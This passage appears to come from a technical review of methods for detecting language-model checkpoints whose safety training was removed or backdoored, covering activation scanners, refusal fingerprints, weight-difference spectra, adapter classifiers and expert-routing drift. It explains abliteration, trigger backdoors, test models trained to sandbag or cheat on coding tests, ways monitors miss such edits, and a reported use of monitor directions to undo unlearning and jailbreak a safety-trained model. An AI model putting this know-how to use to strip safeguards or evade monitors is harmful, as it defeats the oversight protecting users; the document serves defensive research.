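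Across the 14 models, higher separation goes with lower compliance (r = −0.546, p = 0.043), and separation accounts for about 30% of the variation in compliance. The rank correlation, which ignores the size of the differences, is −0.423 and is not statistically significant (p = 0.13). When Messenger used the lowest of the three concept scores, the score the verdict depends on, the ordinary correlation weakened to −0.505 and was no longer statistically significant.

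The individual scores are imprecise too. Across all three concepts, the median 95% confidence interval is 3.4 standard deviations wide, more than twice the distance between the critical and passing thresholds. Of the 42 intervals, 26 include the passing threshold of 3.5, so a different choice of 16 prompt pairs could plausibly have changed those verdicts.

Messenger warns that the scores also tend to run high, because the scanner finds its direction using the same 32 prompts it then scores and keeps whichever layer looks best. The official Llama-3.2-3B scores 8.37, above the top of its own interval. He recommends reporting the bottom of the interval instead, but by that standard only two of the seven official chat models pass on harmful content. The resampling may also be biased, since both base models score slightly below the bottom of their intervals. If so, even the recommended figure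 is somewhat too high.

### From announcement to journal

Google was more confident about the scanner in April 2026 than Messenger is in the journal. *AMS* (2026), a preprint from 10 April, describes the scanner as a tool for verifying whether a model is safe to deploy. Google's blog post *Introducing AMS* (2026), published on 27 April, says that the geometric structure "collapses" when fine-tuning, abliteration or unfiltered training data removes safety training. The post proposes using the scanner to block unsafe models before production and to screen models automatically when users upload them to registries or download them.

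DarkIdol had already passed by then. *AMS* reports the result and suggests that the model might be mislabelled, or that its maker's technique preserves the geometry. The blog post doesn't mention the result. For the journal version, Messenger measured compliance, and DarkIdol's 97% makes it unlikely that someone had mislabelled a safe model. He also reports a result for the abliterated Gemma that contradicts the simple account of a collapse.

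Both versions describe "14 model configurations", but the sets differ. The April set included quantized models and only four official chat models, all of which passed. The journal version covers seven official models, including the Mistral model that failed, and separately reports that quantization had little effect on the scores.

Messenger now writes that treating the baseline comparison as optional was a mistake and that the scanner should not be the only safety check. He recommends behavioural tests for any model that passes the scan. This is sensible, but it removes much of the tool's appeal, since Google had presented it as an answer to the slowness of behavioural testing. The scanner can still quickly find some of the bad models before slower tests are run on the rest.

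### Low separation in a model that refuses

A low score can also come from a model that someone has made safer. In *INSEP*, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) defended models against abliteration by fine-tuning them to reduce the separation between the harmful and harmless groups along the refusal direction, which leaves a smaller difference for abliteration to target. Other terms in the training objective kept the models refusing the harmful requests they had refused before and answering the harmless ones they had answered.

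They minimise the squared difference between the two averages divided by the sum of the two variances. This ratio is proportional to the square of Messenger's separation, and they also measure it at the final token of the prompt. They tested their defence and six earlier ones on eight chat models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, under five attacks. Their defence had the best average on a combined score for robustness and usefulness.

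Brugere and colleagues did not run Google's scanner on the defended models, so nobody knows how many would fail it. But this training should reduce separation by design, so a threshold based on low separation as a sign of missing safety training could flag a model because its developer had protected it. The activation gap used in reference-based tests would probably shrink too. Edits that strengthen safety are otherwise expected to leave that gap intact, and an inspector would have to check the model's replies to recognise this exception.

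### Refusal directions as fingerprints

Other researchers have used similar measurements to find out which model a checkpoint came from. In *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, Xu and Sheng (2026) computed the refusal direction at each layer, averaged the directions over the middle 90% of layers and rescaled the result to length 1. This vector is the model's fingerprint, and the cosine similarity between two fingerprints indicates whether the models are related. They used about 10,000 prompts, though 500 gave nearly the same vector.

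The method matched all 76 derivatives of six model families to the correct family by finding the closest fingerprint. The derivatives included quantized copies, LoRA adapters, fine-tunes and merges. Fingerprints of independently trained models had cosine similarities close to zero.

Xu and Sheng also argue that the fingerprint can reveal safety tampering. Two models with their refusals stripped, one of them by abliteration, had similarities of 0.47 and 0.50, which is low for a derivative but well above the level for unrelated models. But other heavy modifications also produce low similarities. Among relatives of Llama-3.1-8B, a model with many of its weights pruned scored about 0.3 against the others. A model that DeepSeek had trained on a larger model's outputs scored between 0.53 and 0.63 against the unpruned ones. A similarity of 0.5 could therefore mean stripped refusals or some unrelated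 drastic change.

Both stripped examples are versions of Llama 3, whereas the reference models in the study's list are Llama 3.1. Without the score of an unmodified Llama 3 chat model, it is unclear how much of the drop comes from the stripping and how much from the version difference. Messenger's result offers some support, since his abliterated Llama 3.1 had an average direction similarity of 0.45 with its true parent. But two models and one mismatched reference are weak evidence for a tampering test.

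These fingerprints also raise doubts about the scanner's 0.8 limit. For all seven base models that Xu and Sheng tested for robustness, merged derivatives had similarities between 0.67 and 0.79. Fine-tunes of the two Llama 3.1 models scored 0.73 and 0.68. These numbers are not directly comparable to the scanner's because it uses one layer and different prompts. But if it gave similar values, it would fail many popular derivatives whether or not their refusals had changed. The fingerprint establishes a model's lineage. A low similarity can be a reason to check whether a model has lost refusals, but it cannot confirm that it has.

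### Fingerprints that ignore refusal

A fingerprint designed to survive heavy modification is even less useful for finding lost refusals. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *REEF*, compare how two models organise the same set of prompts. For each model, their method records the activations for 200 samples from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and works out how similar every pair of samples is. It then measures how well the two resulting tables agree, using a statistic called centered kernel alignment (CKA):

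CKA(X, Y) = HSIC(X, Y) / √(HSIC(X, X) × HSIC(Y, Y))

X and Y are the two models' activations, and HSIC (the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion) measures the agreement between their similarity tables. The denominator scales the result so that a model compared with itself scores 1. Because the method compares relationships between prompts, the two models can have different numbers of activations, and reordering or uniformly rescaling the activations does not change the score.

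Models derived from Llama-2-7b had an average similarity of 0.96 with it, while unrelated models averaged 0.24. Even Llemma, a mathematics model trained on about 700 billion more tokens after Llama-2-7b, scored 0.996. The derived models include Llama-2-7b-chat, the official version that Meta trained to refuse harmful requests. The fingerprint similarity therefore stays high when a developer adds refusal training, and presumably also when somebody removes it. This means the method can identify copied models but is close to useless for detecting that refusal training has been removed.

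Even lineage is harder to identify when the candidates include close relatives. *Beyond QA Matching* (September 2026) re-ran REEF on 22 suspect models, with other members of the same families among the possible parents. REEF ranked the correct parent first for 15 models and in the top three for 21. Xu and Sheng had reported perfect accuracy for REEF when choosing only between six families, but a reference-based tamper test needs the actual parent. REEF can narrow the choice to a few candidates, which would help with repackaged models of unknown origin, but someone would still have to decide between them.

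A fingerprint can also be strict enough to reject a changed model. Coslett (2026), in *Safety-Alignment Removal as a Model-Identity Failure*, reports that published checkpoints from two model families, stripped of safety alignment with several editing tools, deviated from their expected identity by 7.6 to over 2,300 times the acceptance threshold. Hurtado describes the measurement as a deviation in activation geometry that doesn't depend on any particular direction, so it should detect edits that don't affect the usual refusal direction.

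The method detects that a model differs from the original, but not whether it has lost its refusal behavior. A harmless fine-tune also differs from the original, and a deviation many times the threshold might only mean that the threshold is tight. Using the method to find models stripped of refusal would require knowing how far ordinary derivatives deviate. Coslett also has a commercial interest in the approach, since the work comes from Fall Risk AI, a company that has applied for patents.

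### Training a copy to find the difference

Fingerprints reduce a model to a single score, so an inspector can't use them to find where its behaviour has changed. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) presents a method that ranks types of prompt by how unusually the suspect model processes them. It is designed to find behaviours that appear only under narrow conditions, such as a backdoor triggered by a secret phrase.

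The inspector starts with the suspect model and a public model assumed to be clean, called the anchor. The inspector fine-tunes the anchor on about 10,000 ordinary prompts to reproduce the suspect's activations at every layer. These prompts almost never trigger the hidden behaviour, so the anchor learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but not the hidden behaviour. The inspector then runs new prompts through both models and looks for any where their activations still differ.

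One test model quotes Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter, but not when the user merely mentions the books. On held-out trigger prompts, the difference in activations was 204 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. Prompts that were about Harry Potter but didn't trigger the quotation scored about 6, which is still far above normal. An inspector who knew nothing about the trigger could therefore find its general subject by reading the highest-scoring prompts.

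Haselhorst and colleagues tested 12 suspect models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They scored each on 518 groups of ten prompts, written by a language model whose instructions didn't mention any backdoor. In all eight backdoored models, trigger prompts scored at least 7 standard deviations above normal. The method also worked on a model trained to cheat on coding tests and on one trained to underperform on multiple-choice questions. It was weaker at detecting political censorship. A Qwen model scored 5 on sensitive questions about China, but a DeepSeek model scored only 0.85, well within the normal range.

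The study did not test an abliterated model. Its method depends on the hidden behaviour being rare in the training prompts, and it excludes behaviour without a narrow trigger. An abliterated model is a borderline case because it answers harmful requests without any secret phrase, but such requests are uncommon in ordinary conversation. If the official original served as the anchor and the training prompts contained few harmful requests, the two models might differ only where the original would have refused. This seems plausible but needs an experiment to confirm it.

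The closest evidence comes from two Llama 2 models poisoned with a suffix that acts as a universal jailbreak. The suffix is an arbitrary string, so the method could not find it by searching related topics. But groups of harmful requests ranked near the top even without the suffix, which suggests that the poisoning changed how the models handle refusal in general.

The anchor in that test shared a base model with the suspects but was not their parent, and two separately trained chat models can differ on harmful requests even if nobody has tampered with either. Haselhorst and colleagues think the difference was too concentrated to be ordinary variation, but they have no formal way to distinguish such variation from tampering. The method can therefore show that a suspect differs from its anchor, and on which subjects, but not that the suspect has lost its refusal behaviour. It also requires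 a short training run for every suspect, which would be reasonable for an organisation checking one important model but expensive for a hub with millions.

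## Controlled measurements of weight differences

Comparing weights requires no prompts or training run. An inspector subtracts the reference model's matrices from the suspect model's and studies the difference, so a rare trigger or a badly chosen probe set can't hide the change. But establishing how the change affects behaviour usually requires other evidence.

### From a file hash to singular values

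A file hash shows only whether something changed, but the size of the weight difference also shows by how much. This size is usually measured as the square root of the sum of the squared entries in the difference. In the toy case, deleting the refusal direction produced a difference with rows (−2, −1) and (0, 0), so its size is √5, or about 2.24.

The size of a weight difference mostly reflects how long somebody trained the model. In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) trained adapters (LoRA corrections stored as separate small files) for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Some were trained to prefer harmful answers and others to prefer unhelpful ones. After the same number of training steps, the two kinds were equally large.

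The singular values of a weight-difference matrix describe how much it stretches inputs in different directions. A two-by-two matrix turns the circle of all inputs of length 1 into an ellipse. The two singular values are the lengths of the ellipse's half-axes, so the larger one is the most the matrix can stretch any input. A matrix with thousands of rows and columns has thousands of singular values, each with its own output direction.

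Rank-one energy is the share of the change that lies along the longest axis:

E₁ = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₙ²)

Here σ₁ is the largest singular value, and the denominator equals the square of the difference's size. The score is the same whichever model we subtract from the other.

| Change to the toy matrix | Rows of the difference | Singular values | E₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the refusal direction | (−2, −1) and (0, 0) | 2.24 and 0 | 1 |
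| Adding 0.2 times the identity matrix | (0.2, 0) and (0, 0.2) | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.5 |
| The earlier retraining example | (0.1, −0.2) and (0.3, 0.1) | 0.32 and 0.22 | 0.68 |

A two-by-two matrix can't score below 0.5. A matrix with 4,096 equal singular values would score about 0.0002, so the scores of concentrated and diffuse changes can differ far more in large matrices. Hurtado averages the score over the two matrices in each middle layer that write into the model's running activations.

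Abliteration scores 1 because of how the edit works. Yamaguchi and colleagues write it as

W′ = W − r̂ (r̂ᵀW)

where r̂ is the refusal direction as a column and r̂ᵀW is a row. A column times a row always has rank one. In gpt-oss-20b, a mixture-of-experts model, they removed the same direction from every expert's matrix separately. An inspector would therefore find many rank-one differences that share an output direction, which is probably a stronger clue than a high score in any one matrix. Rank-one energy ignores it.

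### What else raises or lowers the score

A harmless LoRA fine-tune can also score near 1. A rank-16 correction has at most 16 non-zero singular values, so its score can't fall below 1/16. If one value is 20 times as large as each of the other 15, the score is 0.96. A rank-1 correction always scores 1, whatever its maker trained it to do.

Full retraining, which adjusts every weight, can also produce concentrated changes. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) gives a simple case in which training repeatedly on a single input changes a matrix by rank one. Each training step adds a column multiplied by the same row (the input), so the total change is also one column times that row. Training on a narrow set of similar examples should come close to this. Hurtado reports that rank-one energy stayed high in six full fine-tunes of Qwen models even as the models became uncensored. The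 weight differences may well have had ranks in the thousands, but most of their energy was in one direction. This concentration should help detect models uncensored by retraining, but it also worsens the false-alarm rate.

Some protective edits also produce low-rank differences. *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (2026) describes a defence that replaces the output signalling refusal with a random substitute vector, then corrects later matrices so that they respond to the substitute as a refusal signal. The defence makes low-rank updates to matrices that write into the running activations, the same kind of matrices that abliteration edits.

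Removing refusal along several directions lowers the score. Five equally strong directions would give a score of 0.2, so a detector might work better if it summed the shares of the top few singular values.

Quantization also lowers the score, and the size of the drop depends on the size of the matrix. Adding the uniform change of 0.2 to the toy edit reduces the score only from 1 to 0.99. But suppose rounding gives each of the other 4,095 directions in a large matrix a singular value 1/64 as big as the edit's. The squares of these values add up to about the square of the edit's, so the score drops to about 0.5. Since most stripped checkpoints on the hub are quantized copies, a threshold set on unquantized models could miss many of them.

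### Turning a weight difference into a live monitor

Zhong and Raghunathan's method, WeightWatch, uses singular values to choose what to measure while a model runs. It starts with a fine-tuned model and the original model.

1. For the two matrices in each layer that write into the running activations, subtract the original weights from the tuned ones.
2. Find the 20 largest singular values of each difference and keep their output directions.
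3. Run ordinary conversations through the tuned model. After each layer, calculate the cosine similarity between every token's activation and each direction, and record the lowest and highest values.
4. Flag a new input if any of its tokens falls outside the recorded range for any direction, allowing a margin of 0.01.

The link between the weights and the activations is a short calculation. If a matrix receives the input a, the tuned model's output differs from the original's by

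W_tuned a − W_original a = ΔW a

where ΔW is the weight difference. The largest part of that change tends to lie along the top output directions of ΔW. An input that strongly activates newly trained behaviour should therefore push the activations unusually far along one of them. The operator learns where to look from the weights and needs no example of the trigger. In the toy case the top output direction is (1, 0), so subtracting the weights recovers the refusal direction without a single harmful prompt.

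Monitoring more directions raises the chance of a false alarm. Zhong and Raghunathan leave out the last three layers, so a 32-layer model such as Llama 2 7B has 29 × 2 × 20 = 1,160 directions. After n − 1 ordinary conversations, the next one has a 1-in-n chance of setting a new maximum on a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 2t/n. For 1,160 directions and 45,000 conversations, this bound is about 5%. It doubles if the operator keeps separate ranges for the user's tokens and the model's, as Zhong and Raghunathan do. The rates they measured were much lower, presumably because the same odd conversations set the extremes on many directions. The calculation assumes that future traffic resembles past traffic.

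### Backdoors and forgotten material

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on models with backdoors that switch off refusal when a trigger phrase appears. They also tested models that had undergone unlearning, which is training meant to remove chosen knowledge or abilities. They sent the backdoored models harmful requests containing the trigger and asked the unlearned models questions about the removed material.

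| Models | Flagged by the end of the reply | False alarms on ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| Five LoRA backdoors | 100% in four, 67% in one | 0.20–0.42% |
| Backdoors from full fine-tuning, three trigger designs | 100%, 100% and 93% | Below 0.60% |
| Five models poisoned during human-feedback training | 99.8% on average | 0.70% on average |
| Model trained to forget Harry Potter | 91% | 1.79% |
| Zephyr-RMU, trained to forget hazardous biology and hacking | 36% | 0.74% |
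| Circuit Breaker, trained to break down on harmful requests | 95% | 0.90% |

The figures for full fine-tuning replace earlier averages of 99%, 56% and 73%. The original training data had made the fully fine-tuned models incoherent, so Zhong and Raghunathan rebuilt the data and retrained the models.

They attribute the weak LoRA result to its trigger words, which included "2024" and "OpenAI". Both are common in ordinary chats, so the normal range already covered them. That seems to be only part of the reason, because a replacement model with three invented trigger words raised the share from 67% to just 70%.

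These rates apply to the first use of a trigger. After each alarm, the published algorithm widens the normal range to include the flagged input, so the monitor could miss a second use of the same trigger. An operator would have to investigate the first alarm or freeze the ranges.

Zhong and Raghunathan also used these directions to partly undo unlearning. Whenever an activation went out of range along a direction, they subtracted its component along that direction. Unlearning had lowered Zephyr-RMU's score on a test of hazardous biology from 63.7% to 31.2%, and the subtraction raised it to 56.2%. This required ranges so narrow that 8.54% of ordinary inputs set off an alarm. At a false-alarm rate of 0.94%, the score rose only to 39.7%. The same treatment did not work on the Harry Potter model, which still named R. L. Stine as the author.

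With Circuit Breaker, the model complied with 82% of harmful requests when they combined the subtraction with a reply that opened as if the model had already agreed to help, and with none when they used the opening alone. So a method for finding safety training can also help remove its effects while the model runs, without changing the weight file.

### Where activations alone fall short

Zhong and Raghunathan compared WeightWatch with activation-only methods on a poisoned model called trojan5, which refuses harmful requests unless the prompt contains a trigger. They recorded the model's activations just before the first word of each reply and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. On a clean set of harmful and harmless prompts, this separated out the triggered prompts when there were many of them, but not when there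 were only three. On real user prompts, even 100 triggered examples among 1,000 ordinary ones were too few, and an inspector who doesn't know the trigger has no triggered examples at all.

The separation between harmful and harmless prompts also poorly predicted the separation between prompts with and without the trigger. Scanners like Messenger's could therefore pass a backdoored model that refuses normally until somebody uses the trigger.

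Having the original model for comparison was not enough by itself. Zhong and Raghunathan flagged prompts on which the two models' activations were unusually far apart. Across the five models poisoned during human-feedback training, this caught between 12% and 97% of triggered requests, but it also flagged between 39% and 85% of harmful requests with no trigger. Those models had received safety training and poisoning together, and both change the activations, so the total distance combines both effects. WeightWatch instead measures the activations along each direction separately.

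Activation comparisons can still work well for other kinds of change. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that fine-tuning on a narrow subject biases a model's activations strongly enough for simple tools to identify the subject. Haselhorst and colleagues also used activations to find triggered behaviour, but they first had to train a matching copy of the reference. The trojan5 results are therefore mainly evidence against searching one model's activations for a rare trigger without any guide to where it might be.

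### What the directions show in public models

Zhong and Raghunathan also ran many real and synthetic chats through three ordinary instruction-tuned models, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They then read the conversations that produced the most extreme value on each direction. OLMo's included many requests to write prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. Llama's tended to involve solving equations, and Qwen's included Chinese political content. Because OLMo's developers publish their training data, Zhong and Raghunathan could trace several of OLMo's themes to ShareGPT, a collection of users' chatbot conversations.

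When a language model summarised the extreme conversations for each direction, about 6% of the summaries for Qwen and Llama also mentioned refusing, as did 1.6% of those for OLMo. This suggests that ordinary refusal training leaves a visible mark on the weight difference, which would help in detecting tampering. But many directions mix unrelated topics, and a ten-word summary can easily miss one of them. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) starts from the position that weight differences are generally not interpretable by themselves.

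### Backdoored adapters

Adapters are easier to inspect than full checkpoints because the file already contains the weight difference. A LoRA adapter stores two thin matrices whose product is ΔW, so an inspector doesn't need the reference model's weights to compute it.

In *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to recognise backdoored adapters from their raw weights. The network stacks the updates to two attention matrices from every layer and processes the stack much as an image classifier processes a picture. They built 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters to train and test it. When the training and test adapters came from the same attack, the network was at least 98% accurate, and 100 training examples were enough to reach 97%.

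New attacks were much harder to detect. A classifier trained on one way of planting a backdoor was usually between 50% and 64% accurate on another, where guessing would be 50% accurate. Training on three attacks, with changes to the training method, raised accuracy on a fourth to between 90% and 95%. The classifier also needs retraining for every model whose matrices have different dimensions.

*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) uses a much simpler detector. It takes four attention matrices at one layer and calculates five statistics for each, including the size of the update and how concentrated its singular values are. A logistic regression turns those 20 numbers into a score. The researchers calibrated the detector on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each of three model families, and it made no mistakes on another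 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters per family.

The test adapters were new, but the attacks and the two triggers were the same as in calibration, and the clean adapters came from the same kinds of task. There were no false alarms among the 50 clean adapters, but that result is statistically compatible with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 6%, which would be unworkable for a hub screening thousands of uploads.

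The most useful statistic also varies. Size was the weakest in all three families that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested, with an average AUROC of 0.57 to 0.65 when used alone. However, *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that simple size statistics perfectly separated clean from backdoored adapters on a small Qwen model. The adapters were trained differently in the two sets of experiments, so the detectors may partly be responding to how the adapters were trained.

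### From backdoors to refusal removal

Paul's study comes closest to testing these methods on safety removal. He trained eight of his 38 adapters to prefer harmful answers, which raised the model's average compliance with harmful requests to 26.6%, compared with 11.2% for ten normal adapters. A classifier using singular values and their directions separated normal from altered adapters perfectly.

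The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. Paul trained the normal adapters to imitate good answers but used preference training for the harmful ones, so the classifier could have learned to distinguish the two training methods. His comparison of harmful and unhelpful adapters avoids this problem because he used preference training for both. The classifier again scored an AUROC of 1.00, but that test set contained only five adapters. The adapters in each group also shared a random seed and differed mainly in how long he had trained them.

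The result did not hold for adapters made without training. Paul built these by writing activation directions straight into the weights, and aimed some of them at eroding refusal. The classifier trained on preference-tuned adapters scored every one of them as less suspicious than every preference-tuned adapter, an AUROC of 0.00. Sun and colleagues saw the same reversal when they moved their classifier from LoRA to AdaLoRA, a variant that adjusts the rank during training. Paul's directly written adapters could not produce coherent text, so they are a poor proxy for a working stripped model. But abliteration also edits the weights directly without training, so a classifier fitted only to trained adapters could well rate an abliterated model as safe.

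Paul also found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the classifier's score and harmful compliance across 24 adapters. The score is therefore useful for deciding which adapters to test first, but the correlation is too weak for it to replace testing.

WeightWatch's live monitor would probably miss abliteration. Subtracting the weights would reveal the refusal direction, but the edit stops the model's matrices from writing along that direction, so the activations should have almost no component there on any input. The monitor would record a narrow range around zero, and harmful requests would fall inside it. An operator could run the original model on the same traffic and look for requests where only its activations move along the direction, but this would require running both models. Zhong and Raghunathan did not test an abliterated model, so these predictions are based on how the method works.

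There is also less reason to avoid prompts here, because prompts can expose lost refusals without a secret trigger. Weight comparison mainly adds evidence about how the change happened. Rank-one energy is probably the best measure for this, since it needs a threshold but no library of known attacks. Hurtado combines it with the activation gap in an audit of public checkpoints.

### What the comparison requires

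For a full checkpoint, the inspector needs the reference model's weights, though a closely related model may suffice if the true parent is unavailable. When Hurtado compared an abliterated Qwen3 chat model with the pretrained base model instead of the official chat version, rank-one energy fell from 1.0 to 0.77, which was still high enough to detect the abliteration. Inspection without a reference is much less reliable. When Zhong and Raghunathan took singular values from the tuned weights alone, the monitor still flagged every triggered prompt in two of the five models poisoned during human-feedback training. In two others it flagged fewer than 7%, with false alarms at about 10%.

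The inspector also has to read both sets of weights, about 32 gigabytes for an 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, and compute singular values for every matrix examined. Inspecting adapters takes far less data and computation. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues reduce each rank-16 update to a 16-by-16 matrix with the same non-zero singular values.

Finally, each entry in one model has to correspond to the same entry in the other. Pruning that deletes whole rows leaves matrices of different sizes, which can't be subtracted. Reordering is harder to notice because, as *Extracting information from fine-tuned weights* points out, different sets of weights can define the same function. If we swap the two rows of the toy matrix and adjust the next layer to match, the model's replies stay the same, but the difference has rows (−2, 2) and (2, −2) and a rank-one energy of 1, just like the safety-removing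 edit. The size of the difference reveals the swap, since it is 4, larger than the original matrix's 3.74. Zhong and Raghunathan likewise suggest checking the size of the difference to catch shuffled models.

*AWM* (Zeng et al., 2026) compares weight matrices to decide whether two models are related, without subtracting them entry by entry. The method correctly classified all 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs, including models changed by six kinds of further training or modification, and took under 30 seconds on a consumer graphics card. It could help an inspector find a reference for a checkpoint of unknown origin, but measuring rank-one energy would still require matrices whose entries correspond.

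## Controlled measurements of expert routing

For a mixture-of-experts model, an inspector can compare records of which experts processed which tokens, which are much smaller than the weights. The method doesn't apply to dense models, which send every token through the same sub-network. Nearly all the models in the tests described so far are dense.

### How a router picks experts

Each expert layer has its own router, usually a single matrix. Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, write the calculation in three steps. If x is a token's activations as they enter the expert layer and Ψ is the router's matrix, then

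scores = Ψx

p = softmax(scores)

output = Σ pₑ × FFNₑ(x), summed over the k experts with the highest p

FFNₑ is expert e, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Suppose four experts get 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and k is 2. Only the first two experts process the token, and the layer adds 0.5 times the first one's output to 0.3 times the second's.

The choice depends on x as well as on the router's matrix, so an edit elsewhere in the model that changes x can change the routing even if the router stays the same.

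### What a routing log contains

According to its documentation, vLLM, a program for serving models, has a feature called *routed experts replay* that can return a log with each reply. The log lists the ID of every expert chosen for each token in each expert layer. If a model has 40 such layers and uses 22 experts per token in each, a 100-token prompt produces 100 × 40 × 22 = 88,000 IDs, or 176 kilobytes at two bytes each. The log omits the experts' routing weights and outputs.

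*Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes software for training models after pretraining, notes that full logs take a lot of resources to transfer. An inspector mostly needs totals. In *Exploiting Structural Memorization for Expert Pathway Recovery in Distributed Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Li and Li (2026) define a table with a row for each layer and a column for each expert. Each entry is the proportion of tokens for which the router selected that expert. Since the router selects k experts for each token, the entries in a row add up to k, and dividing them by k gives shares that add up to 1.

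### Comparing expert shares

A simple detector runs the reference and the candidate on the same probe set, calculates the shares in each layer, and measures the total variation distance between them:

TV = ½ Σ |aₑ − bₑ|

Here aₑ and bₑ are expert e's shares of the routing in the two models. The result is the fraction of the routing that would have to move to make the shares equal.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
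|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Candidate | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

In this example the distance is ½ × (0.1 + 0 + 0 + 0.1) = 0.1, because a tenth of the routing has moved from expert 1 to expert 4.

If the reference's shares come from 1,000 independent tokens, each using one expert, the standard error of its first share is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 1,000), or about 0.015. If the candidate's share comes from another 1,000 tokens, the difference between the two shares has a standard error of about 0.021. The observed drop of 0.1 is nearly five times that, so the shift is easily measurable.

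In real logs, neighbouring tokens in a prompt share a subject and often a grammar, so they aren't independent. If 1,000 tokens held only as much information as 100 independent ones, the drop would be 1.5 standard errors. Noise also adds up across experts. With 128 equally popular experts, two samples of 1,000 choices from the same model would differ by about 0.2 on average, twice the shift in the example.

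Most of this noise disappears if both models process identical prompts. An unmodified copy should then route tokens to the same experts, except where small numerical differences between serving programs change the routing. Sampling error still limits how far the result applies to other prompts.

### When the traffic changes

On live traffic the two models no longer process the same text, so a change in what users ask for can look exactly like tampering. Suppose the reference shares above come from ordinary chat, and the same model routes code with shares of 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3. If half the traffic becomes code, the combined shares are 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, which match the candidate's shares in the example even though the weights haven't changed. Collecting more tokens doesn't help, because it only reduces sampling noise, and this shift is a real change in routing.

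Engineers who spread experts over many processors have measured the size of such shifts. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FreeBalance*, found that only 4.1% of expert activations overlapped between questions about stories and code completion on an unchanged Qwen3-30B. Wei, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *UltraEP*, saw the popular experts in a larger Qwen3 model change between science, coding and mixed traffic. Even within one subject, the busiest experts varied from batch to batch. *TopoEP* (2026) found that, on average, 15.9% of the eight busiest experts changed between neighbouring batches for mathematics and 20.0% for code.

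*The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports weaker specialisation. In all three models examined, a small "standing committee" of experts handled most of the routing in every subject. The subjects all came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test, so the shared format may explain some of the similarity across subjects. If ordinary traffic behaves the same way, a change of subject would mainly affect the less busy experts, and a detector could partly compensate for it.

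Holding the text constant is a more reliable fix. An operator could run a fixed probe set at regular intervals, or replay a sample of real requests through the reference model and compare the two logs. The replay tests the requests users send, but it requires running a second model. The surrounding text has to match too, including any system prompt (the operator's standing instructions). *Routing Divergence Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Influence in Same-Weight MoE Self-Distillation* (Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim, 2026) showed that putting a worked example before a question changes the routing of the question's own tokens, even with identical weights.

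### Routing drift after fine-tuning

No published study appears to have tested a routing-based detector on public checkpoints whose safety training has been removed. *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment* (Kim, Song et al., 2025) provides the closest evidence. It ran its own fine-tuning and tracked how the models' routing of harmful requests changed.

They measured the drift at the last token of each request with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

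d = Σ pₑ ln(pₑ / qₑ)

Here pₑ and qₑ are the routing probabilities for expert e in the original and the fine-tuned model. If we treat the two rows of the example as probabilities, d is 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.046. If the routing is identical, d is 0. Calculating d requires the probabilities for all the experts, so a log that lists only the chosen experts isn't enough.

Kim and colleagues studied the models OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite during two kinds of training. One used 5,500 harmless Alpaca examples, and the other mixed 5,000 dialogue summaries with 500 harmful examples. Drift increased during training in both cases, and models with more drift gave more unsafe answers. The harmful mixture raised unsafe answers much more than the harmless data did.

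This correlation would appear even if neither drift nor harmfulness caused the other, because both tend to grow with the number of training steps. Kim and colleagues were designing a defence, and they report neither a threshold for separating harmful fine-tunes from harmless ones nor a false-alarm rate. Their results suggest that a detector that responded to any drift would also flag harmless fine-tunes.

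Their defence penalises drift on harmful requests during fine-tuning. The table shows how often models trained on the dialogue mixture gave unsafe answers to harmful requests, as classified by Meta's Llama Guard 4.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 0% | 62% | 5% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 3% | 49% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0% | 70% | 1% |

These runs do not establish whether the choice of experts controls refusal. The adapters changed only the attention matrices, which combine information from different tokens, and left the routers and experts frozen. The penalty could therefore hold the routing in place only by keeping the activations that enter the routers close to the original. Those activations also pass directly to later layers, so keeping them close to the original might preserve refusal even if the routing has little effect on it.

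In these models, the routing changed even though the router matrices did not, so routing logs can reveal a change that comparing the matrices would miss. The drift in OLMoE was largest in the upper layers, and applying the penalty only to the upper half of the model worked about as well as applying it to the whole model. A detector could reasonably concentrate on those layers.

### Signatures of the training data

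Routing can also carry information about a model's training data. Wang, Li and Li fine-tuned four mixture-of-experts models with LoRA on code or medical guidelines and examined the resulting tables of expert use. On the code data, the tables stabilized in fewer than 100 samples for three of the models, but took about 1,000 for Mixtral. Samples averaged 89 tokens, so Mixtral's table required roughly 89,000 tokens, far more than the 1,000 in the worked example.

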